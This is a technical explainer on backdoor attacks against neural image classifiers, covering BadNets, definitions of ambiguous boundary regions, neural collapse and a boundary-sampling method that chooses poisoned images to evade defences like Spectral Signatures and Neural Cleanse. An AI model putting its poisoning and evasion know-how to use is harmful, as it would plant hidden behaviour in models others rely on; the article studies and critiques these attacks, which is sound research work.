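# Backdoor Attacks That Exploit Ambiguous Regions Near a Neural Network's Decision Boundaries

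## How backdoor attacks on classifiers work

In a backdoor attack, an attacker plants a hidden rule in a machine-learning model during training. The model still handles ordinary inputs correctly, but when an input contains a pattern the attacker has chosen, called the trigger, the model assigns it the label the attacker wants, called the target class. Backdoor attacks on neural networks were first demonstrated in 2017, and most research since then concerns image classifiers, which sort photographs of road signs, faces or objects into a fixed list of classes. Some attacks target the regions between classes, where training examples are sparse. Their designers reason that because so few examples determine the classifier's boundaries there, a handful of altered examples might move them.

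### Scores, margins and boundaries

An image classifier of the usual kind has two parts. A feature extractor F, made of many layers, turns an image x into a list of numbers z = F(x), the image's feature vector. A single linear layer, the head, then turns z into one score for each class i:

sᵢ = wᵢ · z + bᵢ

Training sets the vector wᵢ, the number bᵢ and the parameters of F. The classifier outputs the class with the highest score. *The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes the targets of its boundary-based attack in this form. The space containing the vectors z is called the feature space.

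The softmax function converts the scores into confidences that add up to one: pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ). If a sign classifier gives a photograph scores of 4 for "stop", 3 for "speed limit" and 0 for "warning", softmax turns them into confidences of about 72%, 27% and 1%. The confidences depend only on the differences between scores, because the ratio of two confidences is the exponential of the gap between their scores.

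The margin of a class is its score minus the score of its strongest rival, so in this example "stop" has a margin of 1 and "speed limit" a margin of −1. The decision boundary is the set of points at which the top two classes tie. For classes i and j the tie occurs where

(wᵢ − wⱼ) · z + (bᵢ − bⱼ) = 0

which is the equation of a flat surface in feature space. It serves as a boundary only where no third class outscores both. A feature vector lies at a distance of |sᵢ − sⱼ| / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ from that surface, and so two images with the same margin can lie at different distances from the boundary if their strongest rivals differ. The flatness also holds only in feature space. Because F is not linear, the same boundary can bend and fold among the images themselves.

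The class prototype μᵢ, which also recurs in this literature, is the average feature vector of the examples in class i. It conveniently summarizes where a class sits, but the head does not use it, because the scores depend only on wᵢ and bᵢ.

### BadNets: a stop sign from training to test

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) presented the first backdoor attack on a classifier in *BadNets*. Their more realistic experiment used 8,612 photographs of US stop, speed limit and warning signs, with one class for each type. To make a poisoned example, they superimposed a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on a training photograph of a stop sign and changed the label to "speed limit". They then trained a standard network on the clean and poisoned photographs together.

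Training reduces a loss, a measure of error summed over all the examples. In *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) split this sum into a part for clean examples and a part for poisoned ones, and the same optimisation works on both. The clean part falls when the network classifies stop signs correctly, and the poisoned part falls when it classifies almost identical pictures, with a yellow square added, as speed limits. The square is the reliable difference between the two groups, so the network can lower the whole sum by learning features that respond to it.

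Because the head is linear, we can calculate how strong that response has to be. If adding the trigger moves an image's feature vector from z to z + d, the lead of "stop" over "speed limit" shrinks by (w_speed − w_stop) · d. The label flips once this reduction exceeds the clean image's lead, so an image near the boundary needs a smaller reduction than one deep inside its class.

Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of their traffic-sign network that became active only when the trigger was present. In tests, the network classified 90.3% of stop signs as speed limits when the trigger was the yellow square, 94.2% when it was a picture of a bomb, and 93.7% when it was a picture of a flower. The researchers also stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

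The three backdoored networks averaged 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% accuracy on clean signs, compared with 90.0% for an honestly trained one. A user who checked only the average would have had little reason to object, but would have missed a larger loss in the target class. In the network backdoored with the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs dropped from 88.3% to 76.3%.

The attack worked even better on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. One version of the trigger was a single bright pixel in a corner that is always dark in ordinary images. The researchers tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. Error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of triggered digits failed to receive the attacker's label.

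### Measuring an attack

Researchers describe most experiments with three numbers. The poison rate is the share of training examples that the attacker altered. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger, and a successful attack keeps it close to the accuracy of a model trained on unaltered data.

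Guo and colleagues exclude images that already belong to the target class when calculating the attack's success rate. Otherwise, on a test set with ten equally sized classes, a perfect classifier with no backdoor would score 10% by labelling the target class correctly.

Poison rates vary widely. The MNIST attack still worked when poisoned images made up 10% of the training set. Guo and colleagues recount that in the same year, Chen and colleagues blended black-framed glasses into photographs of faces and reached a success rate above 90% with a poison rate of about 0.01%. The overall rate also doesn't show how concentrated the poison is within a class. If an attacker alters 500 images in a set of 50,000, the poison rate is 1%, but if all 500 come from a single class of 5,000, the rate within that class is 10%.

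Backdoor attacks handle labels in one of two ways. In a dirty-label attack such as BadNets, the attacker adds the trigger to images from other classes and relabels them as the target class. Anyone who looks at these images can see that the labels are wrong. In a clean-label attack, the attacker leaves the labels unchanged and usually adds the trigger to images that already belong to the target class, so that the model sees the trigger and the label together. This is harder because the images' ordinary features already account for their label, so training relies less on the trigger. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples but assume a more realistic attacker.

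Triggers can also take forms other than stickers. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) lists local patches, faint patterns spread across the image or its frequencies, natural attributes such as glasses, and geometric warps.

### What the attacker controls and knows

The weakest attacker in this literature can only add data. Guo and colleagues give the example of someone who releases poisoned images on the internet and waits for a company to collect them. This attacker does not control the loss, the learning rate or the number of passes through the data. They might not control the labels either, because the company may do its own labelling, and this is largely why the clean-label setting exists.

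BadNets assumed a stronger attacker, who trains the network. A user sends a network design and a dataset to an outside firm, receives the trained parameters, and accepts them if accuracy on a private validation set is high enough. Gu and colleagues planted their backdoors by poisoning data, so later authors treat BadNets as the model of a data-poisoning attack. But in some MNIST runs they had to change the step size and batch size to get training to converge. An attacker who can only contribute images can't do this, so their results are not quite evidence of what such an attacker could achieve.

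An attacker who supplies a finished model can also edit its parameters by hand. Another experiment in BadNets simulated an unsuspecting user retraining the last layers of a backdoored US sign network on Swedish signs. The resulting network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs and 61.6% of signs with the trigger. Multiplying the input weights of the US network's trigger-sensitive neurons by 20 before retraining lowered accuracy to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on clean ones.

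However the backdoor was planted, someone must later present the trigger to the deployed model. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data.

An attacker's knowledge of a system is distinct from her control over it. NIST defines the terms by knowledge. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture, a black-box attacker has little or none, and a gray-box attacker falls in between, for example by knowing the architecture but not the parameters. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, use the same terms to cover control as well, so their white-box attacker has both knowledge of the training process and access to it. Feng and colleagues limit the attacker to adding data in all three settings and vary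 only her knowledge. Comparing "black-box" results from different papers therefore requires checking how each paper defines the term.

The attacker's knowledge matters because many attacks need a feature space to work in, and an attacker who controls only the data normally acts before the victim model, the one trained on the poisoned data, exists. Even with white-box knowledge, the attacker has no final weights to read and therefore uses a surrogate model in place of the victim's. Feng and colleagues assume a pretrained surrogate and a local dataset much smaller than the victim's. In their white-box setting, the surrogate has the victim's architecture and the local data come from the same distribution as the victim's. In the gray-box setting, the attacker knows the task and can approximate the type of model. In the black-box setting, the attacker has only public models and public or synthetic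 data.

An attack designed on a surrogate works only if it transfers, meaning that it has a similar effect on the victim. Earlier research gives some reason to expect this. NIST cites several studies in which separately trained models learned intersecting decision boundaries, and one that traced transfer to the victim's vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity. However, two networks do not share a coordinate system for their features, so an image that lies near a boundary in the surrogate may lie well inside a class in the victim. This is a serious problem for attacks that depend on nearness to a boundary.

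### Backdoors and adversarial examples

Backdoor attacks and adversarial examples both make a classifier err on a slightly altered image, but they work differently. To produce an adversarial example, an attacker leaves the trained model unchanged and searches at test time for a small change to the input that moves it across an existing decision boundary. In a backdoor attack, the attacker first picks a pattern and then interferes with training so that the model responds to it. Gu and colleagues compare adversarial examples to bugs in a non-malicious model, whereas a backdoor is put there by an attacker. They expected backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples were eliminated, because neural networks are meant to recognise properties of an input and treat them specially.

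Their traffic-sign data also show how to separate the effect of the yellow square itself from that of the backdoor. Adding the square lowered the accuracy of a network trained on clean data from 90.0% to 82.0%. On a network they had poisoned to give signs with the square random wrong labels, accuracy on those signs was 1.3%. The square itself accounts for eight points of the drop, and the backdoor accounts for the rest.

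The distinction is less clear when the attacker optimises the trigger. Guo and colleagues describe an attack by Zhong and colleagues in which the trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation, a single faint pattern that pushes many different images towards the target class on a surrogate model. With poison rates between 1.7% and 4.7%, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time on German traffic signs. Such a pattern may cause some misclassifications even on an unpoisoned model, so the success rate of this kind of attack means little unless it is also measured on a clean model.

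### Where a defender can act

The main ways to defend against a backdoor are to filter the training data, inspect the finished model, screen inputs as they arrive, and repair the model. A company that trains its own model can do all four, and can also alter the training procedure to make it more robust. A customer who receives a finished model can do only the last three, because they never see the training data. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 defence papers and found that nearly 60% propose defences that act after training, about a third intervene during it, and very few focus on the data beforehand, although they consider it more effective to intervene at the earlier stages.

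Filters for training data often rely on latent separability, the tendency of poisoned and clean examples of the target class to form separate clusters in feature space. NIST reports that filtering works better when the attacker controls a fairly large fraction of the data and worse against stealthy attacks. When the poison rate is low, most of the examples a filter flags may also be clean. Suppose 5 images in 50,000 are poisoned and a filter wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It will flag about 500 clean images and at most 5 poisoned ones. A trainer can probably discard them all without much harm, but a person checking them by hand would find at most about one poisoned image in every hundred.

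Defenders often inspect a model by trying to reconstruct the trigger, searching for a pattern that reliably makes the model assign test images to one class. NIST notes that this approach generally assumes a fixed pattern and has difficulty with triggers that change with the input. Input screening has to be fast enough not to slow the system down. Repair usually means pruning neurons, fine-tuning or retraining. According to Guo and colleagues, it should bring the attack success rate close to zero and keep clean accuracy about the same.

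All of these methods look for a measurable difference that the backdoor leaves in inputs, features or parameters. They must assume something about what that difference will be, because Khaddaj and colleagues, whose result NIST summarises, showed that without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature of the data. Their own defence assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training set.

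## What counts as an ambiguous region near a decision boundary

An ambiguous region is the part of feature space close to a boundary between classes. Attacks that use it usually assume it holds few clean examples. Researchers have defined "close to a boundary" in three ways, by comparing softmax confidences, raw scores, or distances to class prototypes. These definitions can pick out very different points, so whether the region is sparse may depend on which one is used.

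### Three definitions

Feng and colleagues define a band around the plane midway between two class prototypes. For classes with prototypes μ₁ and μ₂, a feature vector z belongs to the band if

|(z − (μ₁ + μ₂)/2) · (μ₁ − μ₂)| ≤ ε

where ε is a small positive number. Expanding the squared distances from z to the two prototypes gives a simpler reading. The ‖z‖² terms cancel, which leaves

‖z − μ₂‖² − ‖z − μ₁‖² = 2 (z − (μ₁ + μ₂)/2) · (μ₁ − μ₂)

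The band is therefore the set of points whose squared distances to the two prototypes differ by at most 2ε. The condition does not limit how large either distance can be.

He, Xing and colleagues (2023), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling*, needed a rule for choosing which training images to poison. They considered measuring each image's distance to the centre of the target class, judged this too slow for large datasets, and used confidences. If a model gives an image confidence p_y for its labelled class y and p_t for the target class t, the image is a boundary sample when

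|p_y − p_t| ≤ ε

With a threshold of 0.2, an image qualifies if the model gives 55% confidence to its own class and 40% to the target class, but not if it gives 70% and 20%. Read literally, the rule also covers every image already in the target class, because y and t are the same and the gap is zero. The attack must exclude those images, since they alone make up 10% of a balanced ten-class dataset.

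The remaining definition follows the decision boundary most directly because it counts a point as ambiguous if its top class has a margin close to zero.

### A worked example

Suppose a two-dimensional feature space has class A's prototype at (2, 0) and class B's at (−2, 0), and ε is 0.4. The midpoint is the origin and the difference between the prototypes is (4, 0), so the expression in the band's definition reduces to 4z₁. The band is therefore |z₁| ≤ 0.1, a vertical strip 0.2 wide and infinitely long. It contains the origin, which is 2 away from each prototype. It also contains (0, 10), which is about 10.2 away from each and may be far from any example of either class.

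Now add a class C with its prototype at (0, 3). This point also lies in the strip between A and B, and so the strip runs straight through the centre of class C. To compare the other definitions we need a head, and the simplest choice is one that assigns each point to its nearest prototype, with wᵢ = μᵢ and bᵢ = −‖μᵢ‖²/2. It gives these results:

| Point | Confidence for A, B and C | In the A–B band? | Margin of the top class |
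|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 48%, 48%, 4% | Yes | 0 |
| (0, 5/6) | 33%, 33%, 33% | Yes | 0 |
| (0, 3) | 0.15%, 0.15%, 99.7% | Yes | 6.5 |
| (0, 10) | almost 0, almost 0, almost 100% | Yes | 27.5 |

The gap between the confidences for A and B is zero at all four points in the table, so only the margin distinguishes the real ties from the two points that the head assigns to C with near certainty.

Feng and colleagues also use a multi-class band, which contains only the points that lie in the band of every pair of classes. In the example, a point (0, t) is equally far from all three prototypes when 4 + t² = (3 − t)², which gives t = 5/6. The multi-class band is a small hexagon around (0, 5/6) that extends 0.1 to either side and vertically from about 0.70 to 0.97. It excludes both (0, 3) and (0, 10).

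However, a multi-class band may not exist. If we add a fourth class at (0, −3), no point in the plane is equally far from all four prototypes, and the band is empty until ε reaches 2.5. In real feature spaces, the band is usually too large instead. ResNet-18, a standard image network, produces feature vectors with 512 entries. With ten classes, equal distance to all the prototypes imposes only nine independent conditions, so the points that satisfy them form a 503-dimensional set that extends indefinitely. A feature vector can therefore lie in the multi-class band and still be far from every example the network has processed.

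### Where the definitions come apart

The plane midway between two prototypes may not be the classifier's boundary, because prototypes are averages and don't reflect how widely a class spreads. Suppose the examples of class A lie between z₁ = 0.5 and z₁ = 3.5, and those of class B lie between −2.1 and −1.9. The prototypes are still at 2 and −2. A support vector machine, which places the boundary to leave the widest possible gap between the classes, would put it at −0.7, well outside the band. *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges* (2023) argues that training on cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, approximates a multi-class support vector machine late in training.

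The midplane and the boundary coincide under certain conditions. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied networks whose training continued after they already classified essentially all their training images correctly. They found that the feature vectors of each class shrink towards the class mean, and that the class means move towards equal distances from one another. The head's weight vectors become proportional to the class means, measured from the overall mean, and the network's decisions approach the rule of choosing the nearest class mean. They called this pattern neural collapse. They also proved that, for a head that minimises squared error or maximises the margin, the last two properties follow if the first two hold exactly.

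In that final state, the difference between two classes' scores is α times the expression in the band's definition, where α is a constant equal to the ratio of the weight vectors to the means. The band then follows the boundary, and within a band of size ε the two scores differ by at most αε.

Papyan and colleagues tested the nearest-mean rule on three network designs and seven datasets. The share of test images for which the network's label differed from that of the nearest training mean fell towards zero as training continued. This is only limited evidence about boundaries, because most test images probably lie well inside a class, where a slightly misplaced boundary would not change the label. The experiments used balanced classes, no data augmentation and 300 to 350 passes through the data. A victim who trains differently may get a network that follows the nearest-mean rule less closely.

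The meaning of ε also changes within the paper by Feng and colleagues. Their definition multiplies by the full difference between the prototypes, so the band extends ε / ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖ on each side of the midplane. Their Proposition 2, which states when triggered inputs fall inside the band, first divides that difference by its length, so its bound is a distance. In the example, ε = 0.4 means |z₁| ≤ 0.1 under the definition and |z₁| ≤ 0.4 under the proposition. Multiplying the proposition's bound by the distance between the prototypes fixes the mismatch, but the required ε then differs between pairs of classes.

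In their appendix, they also take membership of the band to guarantee that the target class's score trails the original class's score by at most ε. This does not follow from the definition for an arbitrary head. It does hold in the collapsed state if α is at most 1, and for the head in the worked example, where α is exactly 1.

The confidence gap has a different weakness. For any two classes, softmax gives

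p_y − p_t = (p_y + p_t) · tanh((s_y − s_t)/2)

The gap can be small because the scores are close, or because the model gives almost no confidence to either class. Suppose a model gives an image labelled "cat" 97% confidence for "dog", 2% for "cat" and 0.1% for "ship", the target class. The gap between "cat" and "ship" is only 0.019, far below a threshold of 0.2. Yet their scores differ by about 3, and the model confidently classifies the image as a dog. He and colleagues note that the labelled class has the highest score when an image is correctly classified, which rules out such cases. But their definition does not require correct classification, so mislabelled training images could meet it.

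When two classes share nearly all the confidence, a gap of 0.2 corresponds to confidences of 60% and 40%, or a score difference of about 0.41. Multiplying all the scores by ten would not move the decision boundary, but it would make the region with a gap below 0.2 ten times narrower. Longer training tends to raise confidence on the training images, so the same threshold can describe a narrower region in one surrogate model than in another.

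### Do few clean examples lie there?

Feng and colleagues say their band holds a negligible fraction of the training features, but they give no count. Their proof assumes, more specifically, that for some constant ν and every t up to 1, the share of clean examples with margins within t of zero is at most νt. This rules out examples piling up at the boundary, but does not by itself make them sparse there. If margins were spread evenly between 0 and 10, the assumption would hold with ν = 0.1, and examples would be just as common near the boundary as anywhere else in that range. The paper gives no value for ν, which determines how sparse the region is.

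He and colleagues give a rough count of ambiguous images. They trained a ResNet-18 surrogate on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. For one target class, a confidence gap of at most 0.2 corresponded to a poison rate of 0.2%, or 100 images, which is about one in 450 of the images outside that class. If the gaps had been spread evenly between 0 and 1, one image in five would have qualified.

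The figure does not carry over reliably to other models. In experiments where the attacker also controls training, He and colleagues match a threshold of 0.37 to a poison rate written as 0.1. If this means 10%, a threshold less than twice as wide selected fifty times as many images. If it means 0.1%, the wider threshold selected fewer images than the narrower one. In either case, the number of boundary samples must depend heavily on which model computes the confidences.

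Neural collapse gives a reason to expect few training examples near decision boundaries. Late in training, feature vectors gather around their class means, so fewer remain between the means. *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges* reports that the margins between every two classes increase during this phase.

But the same geometry undermines the claim that the two-class band has low density. If all the class means are equally far apart, the midplane between any two of them contains all the others. With ten balanced classes, the band between two of them would contain the means of the other eight, and under complete collapse it would contain 80% of the training examples. The claim makes sense only with a further condition, for example that the two classes are the two nearest to the point. The multi-class band avoids the problem if ε is small, because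 a class mean is much closer to itself than to any other mean.

The evidence for collapse is weaker for images outside the training set. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) measured how far feature vectors spread around their class means, relative to the spread between classes. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the training features collapsed but the test features did not. With larger training sets, the test features collapsed more and the training features collapsed less. In some settings, such as VGG networks (another standard design) on CIFAR-10, even the training features remained noticeably spread out.

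Hui and colleagues also explain why complete collapse on test data is implausible. If a network mapped every new image to the mean of its correct class regardless of training set size, ten training images would be enough to recover the best possible classifier. A review, *Neural Collapse* (2022), concludes that the degree of collapse on test data depends on the dataset.

The difference between training and test data matters because an attacker relies on sparsity in both, for different reasons. If few clean training examples lie near the boundary, training can move it there with little increase in the loss on clean examples. Moving the boundary also reduces clean accuracy only slightly if few clean test inputs lie near it. Neural collapse supports the assumption about training examples better than the one about test inputs. But the measurements are of average spread within classes, and a class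 can be compact on average while a few of its examples lie close to a boundary.

### Images that people find ambiguous

An image near a network's decision boundary may look clear to a person. Feng and colleagues optimise their trigger to move feature vectors into the space between classes, yet they describe the poisoned images as visually indistinguishable from the originals. A person looking at one would see an ordinary dog or lorry and have no reason to doubt the label.

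A network can also be confident about an input that people find ambiguous. A blurred photograph might show either a cat or a dog, but a network that has trained on it many times may give its label nearly full confidence. Papyan and colleagues counted training accuracy of 99.6% or 99.9%, depending on the dataset, as effectively perfect because several standard datasets reportedly contain inconsistent or wrong labels. A network at that level has fitted almost every label, including most of the doubtful ones.

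Distance in pixel space is also a poor guide to ambiguity. He et al. measured how far each CIFAR-10 image lies from its class average, both in pixel space and in the feature space of a backdoored ResNet-18. They found no obvious relationship between the two distances, and some images that were outliers in pixel space lay very close to the class centre in feature space. Removing images that look unclear to people or have unusual pixels would therefore not reliably remove the ones a model finds ambiguous.

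### Ambiguity before and after poisoning

An image is ambiguous only relative to a particular model. The attacker's prototypes or confidences come from a surrogate model, so an image that is ambiguous for the surrogate may not be ambiguous for the victim model.

To check how well two models agree on boundary samples, He and colleagues selected 100 for the same target class with ResNet-18 and 100 with VGG-16. The two sets shared 67% of their images. This overlap is substantial, since two random selections of 100 from the 45,000 eligible images would share fewer than one image on average. However, both networks were accurate classifiers of the same dataset, and an attacker with different data might do worse. The overlap also doesn't show whether the remaining third of the images lay just beyond the second model's cut-off or deep inside a class.

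Poisoning can then remove the ambiguity that the attacker started with. In the two-class version of the worked example, suppose the target class is A and the trigger moves an input to the origin, where the surrogate gives A and B 50% each. If training on the poisoned data raises A's bias by 2, the boundary moves from z₁ = 0 to z₁ = −0.5, and the victim gives A 88% confidence at the origin. The victim could also become confident without moving the boundary, if its feature extractor learns to move triggered inputs towards A's prototype.

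Hui and colleagues conjecture informally that, with long enough training of a suitable network, every training example's feature vector converges to the mean of the class it is labelled with. The conjecture covers any training set with at least two labels, including a poisoned one. If it holds, a boundary sample relabelled as the target class would end up at that class's mean.

*Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists noise-free labels among the conditions for neural collapse and explains that identical or very similar feature vectors should belong to the same class. Relabelled boundary samples may violate that condition. He and colleagues plotted the features of backdoored networks whose poisoned images were chosen at random. Most of the poisoned images formed a cluster outside the clean examples of the target class, so the images labelled as that class had not all converged to one point.

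Attack success rates do not measure the victim model's confidence, because a triggered input counts as a success whether the model gives the target class 51% confidence or 99%. Feng and colleagues report success rates above 90% in most of their tests but do not report the model's confidence, so the triggered inputs could lie deep inside the target class's region or just across its boundary.

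## Poisoning training examples that already lie near the boundary

Most backdoor attacks that alter only a few training images choose those images at random. He et al. kept existing triggers and changed only how the images are chosen. Their method, confidence-driven boundary sampling, poisons images near the model's decision boundary. It is meant to make the poison harder to detect and remove, though the backdoor is somewhat weaker.

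### Why randomly chosen images stand out

He and colleagues started by measuring two distances for randomly chosen images. They first measured how far each image's feature vector lay from the centre of its own class in a network trained on clean data. They then added the trigger, trained a second network on the poisoned data, and measured how far each triggered image's vector lay from the centre of the target class. They did this for BadNets and for Blend, Chen and colleagues' attack, which mixes a faint picture into the whole image.

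Because the images were chosen at random, most were typical and lay close to the centre of their own class. The closer an image had been to its own class centre, the farther it tended to be from the target class after poisoning. An outlier detector that examines the target class should therefore find typical images from other classes most easily.

However, an image's distance from its own class centre does not show which other class it lies towards. An unusual photograph of a dog might lie towards the cats or the horses. The confidence rule accounts for direction because it compares the image's own class with the target class.

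To apply the rule, the attacker trains a surrogate model on the clean training set, selects the images with the smallest confidence gaps, adds the trigger to them and changes their labels to the target class. In the main experiments, the attacker has the entire clean training set and can alter any image in it, which is a generous assumption for someone who only contributes data.

### The two-disc model

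To explain the pattern, He and colleagues analysed a support vector machine that separates two classes in a plane. The points in each class are spread evenly over a disc of radius r. The target class is centred on the origin and the other class on μ₁. The attacker takes one point z from the other class, uses the trigger to move it to z′ = z + d, and labels z′ as the target class. At test time, the trigger moves every point of the other class by d.

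Their measure of concealment is the Mahalanobis distance, which expresses how far a point lies from a class relative to the spread of that class. Points spread evenly over a disc have a variance of r²/4 in every direction. As the number of clean examples grows, the squared distance of the poisoned point from the target class therefore tends to

4‖z′‖² / r²

With r = 1, a poisoned point 1.5 from the target's centre has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 9, and one 3 from the centre has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 36. The nearer point is much less conspicuous, but it is still an outlier, because clean points in the target disc have squared distances of at most 4, with an average of 2.

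To estimate the attack success rate, they assume unlimited clean data and a boundary that can separate the two labelled groups perfectly. The machine then places the boundary halfway between z′ and the nearest point of the other disc, at a distance of (‖z′ − μ₁‖ + r)/2 from μ₁. The trigger moves the centre of the other class towards this boundary by ‖d‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between d and the line from μ₁ to z′. The success rate therefore increases with

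‖d‖ cos θ − ‖z′ − μ₁‖/2 − r/2

For a given trigger, a poisoned point that stays close to its original class is more useful to the attacker because it moves the boundary further into that class's region.

We can put numbers on the trade-off. Suppose r = 1, the centres are 4.5 apart, and the trigger moves every point by 2, straight towards the target class. The attacker can poison the point of the other class nearest to the target, which starts at a distance of 3.5 from the target's centre, or one on the far side of its own class centre, which starts at 5. The formulas give these results:

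| Poisoned point | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Boundary's distance from target centre | Triggered points classified as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.25 | 34% |
| Moved from 3.5 to 1.5 | 9 | 2.5 | 50% |
| Moved from 5 to 3 | 36 | 3.25 | 93% |

Even without poisoning, the trigger moves 34% of the points across the boundary. Poisoning the nearer point raises that share by 16 percentage points, and poisoning the farther one raises it by 59.

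So in this model, the attacker does not benefit from a boundary that is easy to move. The nearer point is better hidden but moves the boundary less, and He and colleagues attribute its lower success rate to this smaller shift.

The trade-off disappears if the trigger is too weak. With a displacement of 1 instead of 2, the point that started at 5 would move only to 4, which is still inside its original class, so no straight line could separate the two labelled groups. As He and colleagues point out, a single mislabelled point among many clean ones would have almost no effect on a support vector machine that tolerates some errors. The nearer point would move to 2.5 and still shift the boundary, so the attacker would do better with it on both counts.

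The model leaves out much of what happens in a neural network. Its features are fixed, whereas a real feature extractor changes during training and can learn to respond to the trigger, as the BadNets traffic-sign network did, so z′ partly depends on the training that the model is supposed to explain. The model also has only two classes and one poisoned point, which can determine the boundary by itself. In the experiments, 100 poisoned images are mixed with thousands of clean ones, and the network's loss averages over all of them. The Mahalanobis distance describes how visible a point is to an outlier detector and does not obviously apply to a defence that reconstructs triggers. The measured correlation between the two distances is therefore more direct evidence for the method than the theorem is.

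### Results on CIFAR-10

He and colleagues ran their main tests on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18 for both the surrogate and the victim. They poisoned 100 images, or 0.2% of the training set, and averaged the results over five runs. Besides BadNets and Blend, they used two adaptive attacks, which weaken the link between trigger and label by adding the trigger to some images without relabelling them.

They applied four defences. Spectral Signatures removes training examples whose features look like outliers, STRIP looks for inputs whose predictions stay unusually stable under perturbation, and Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger. Anti-Backdoor Learning isolates the training examples with the lowest loss and makes the network unlearn them. The table shows attack success rates in percent, first for random selection and then for boundary selection:

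| Attack | No defence | Spectral Signatures | STRIP | Anti-Backdoor Learning | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9 → 93.6 | 0.5 → 20.2 | 0.4 → 23.7 | 16.8 → 31.3 | 1.1 → 24.6 |
| Blend | 89.7 → 86.5 | 43.7 → 55.7 | 54.7 → 60.6 | 57.2 → 65.7 | 82.5 → 81.7 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 76.5 → 73.6 | 62.0 → 70.1 | 0.7 → 8.6 | 4.5 → 6.9 | 72.4 → 74.2 |
| Adaptive-Patch | 97.5 → 95.1 | 93.1 → 93.7 | 21.3 → 29.8 | 5.2 → 8.7 | 2.2 → 14.3 |

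As predicted, there is a trade-off. Boundary selection lowers the success rate of every undefended attack but raises it in 15 of the 16 defended cases. The gains are largest for BadNets, which the defences almost eliminate when the attacker chooses images at random. Some of the other gains are too small to mean much. For Adaptive-Patch under Spectral Signatures, for example, the gain is 0.6 points and the standard error for random selection is 2.3.

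Even with boundary selection, fewer than half of the triggered images receive the target label in nine of these 16 defended cases. For BadNets, at most a quarter receive it after Spectral Signatures, STRIP or Neural Cleanse. In the other seven cases, the attack succeeds more than half the time, but in six of them it already did so with random selection. The exception is Blend under Spectral Signatures, where boundary selection raises the success rate from below half to above it.

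The exception in the table is Blend under Neural Cleanse. This defence barely affects Blend even when the images are chosen at random, so boundary selection has little to gain and still does worse than random selection, as it does without a defence. Blend is a similar exception under SCAn, a defence that analyses how features vary within each class. Its success rate there was 84.4% with random selection and 78.3% with boundary selection.

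In the main BadNets test, Spectral Signatures probably removed considerably more than half of the 100 boundary samples. In a separate test without a defence, 50 boundary samples were enough for a 91.8% success rate, so if the filter had removed only half, we would expect a rate near that level. The rate was 20.2%. This inference assumes that the images the filter missed were about as effective as the others.

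These percentages may be less precise than their reported standard errors, all below one point, suggest. An appendix to the same paper gives the success rate for BadNets with boundary selection as 23.2% after Spectral Signatures and 26.2% after STRIP, while the main text gives 20.2% and 23.7%.

### Other victims, datasets and attackers

The method still worked when the victim was a VGG-16 and the surrogate remained a ResNet-18. For BadNets, boundary selection changed the success rate as follows:

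- without a defence, from 99.7% to 94.5%;
- after Spectral Signatures, from 1.9% to 11.8%;
- after STRIP, from 0.8% to 15.7%;
- after Neural Cleanse, from 2.5% to 17.5%.

The gain under Spectral Signatures was about half as large as on ResNet-18, and the gains under STRIP and Neural Cleanse were about a third smaller. Blend under Neural Cleanse was again an exception. Here too, the surrogate and the victim shared a dataset.

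The changes for BadNets were similar on two other image collections. On ImageNet-1k, which has more than 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, the success rate after Spectral Signatures rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. On GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, it rose from 1.2% to 18.4%. The method had a smaller effect on CIFAR-100, where the rate rose from 0.6% to 6.5%.

He and colleagues also tested attacks in which the attacker controls the victim's training. Boundary selection helped most with Wasserstein Backdoor, which already trains the network to produce similar features for poisoned and clean inputs. Against fine-pruning, a defence that removes neurons which clean inputs rarely activate, boundary selection raised the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 from 20.8% to 28.3%. For WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warping of the image, the rate rose only from 4.8% to 8.2%. He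 and colleagues suggest that the random noise WaNet adds to some images may move boundary samples away from the boundary.

Clean accuracy was higher with boundary selection than with random selection in every comparison. For BadNets on ResNet-18, it was 95.1% versus 92.5%. He and colleagues explain that poison near the boundary changes the boundary less. This agrees with the two-disc model, but the size of the difference is puzzling. A clean ResNet-18 reached 95.5%, so altering only 100 randomly selected images out of 50,000 appears to have lowered accuracy by three points.

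### How close is close enough?

In a test with 50 poisoned images, He and colleagues varied how close to the boundary an image had to be. Without a defence, BadNets grew stronger as they admitted more distant images. With defences in place, it was strongest at an intermediate distance and weaker when they used only the very closest images, even though those should be the best hidden under the two-disc model.

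This does not refute the model, because the success rate after a defence depends on both how many poisoned images escape it and how strong a backdoor those images plant. The images closest to the boundary might escape most often but plant too weak a backdoor. Images with a very large confidence gap did worse under defences than random ones, which fits the original observation about typical images.

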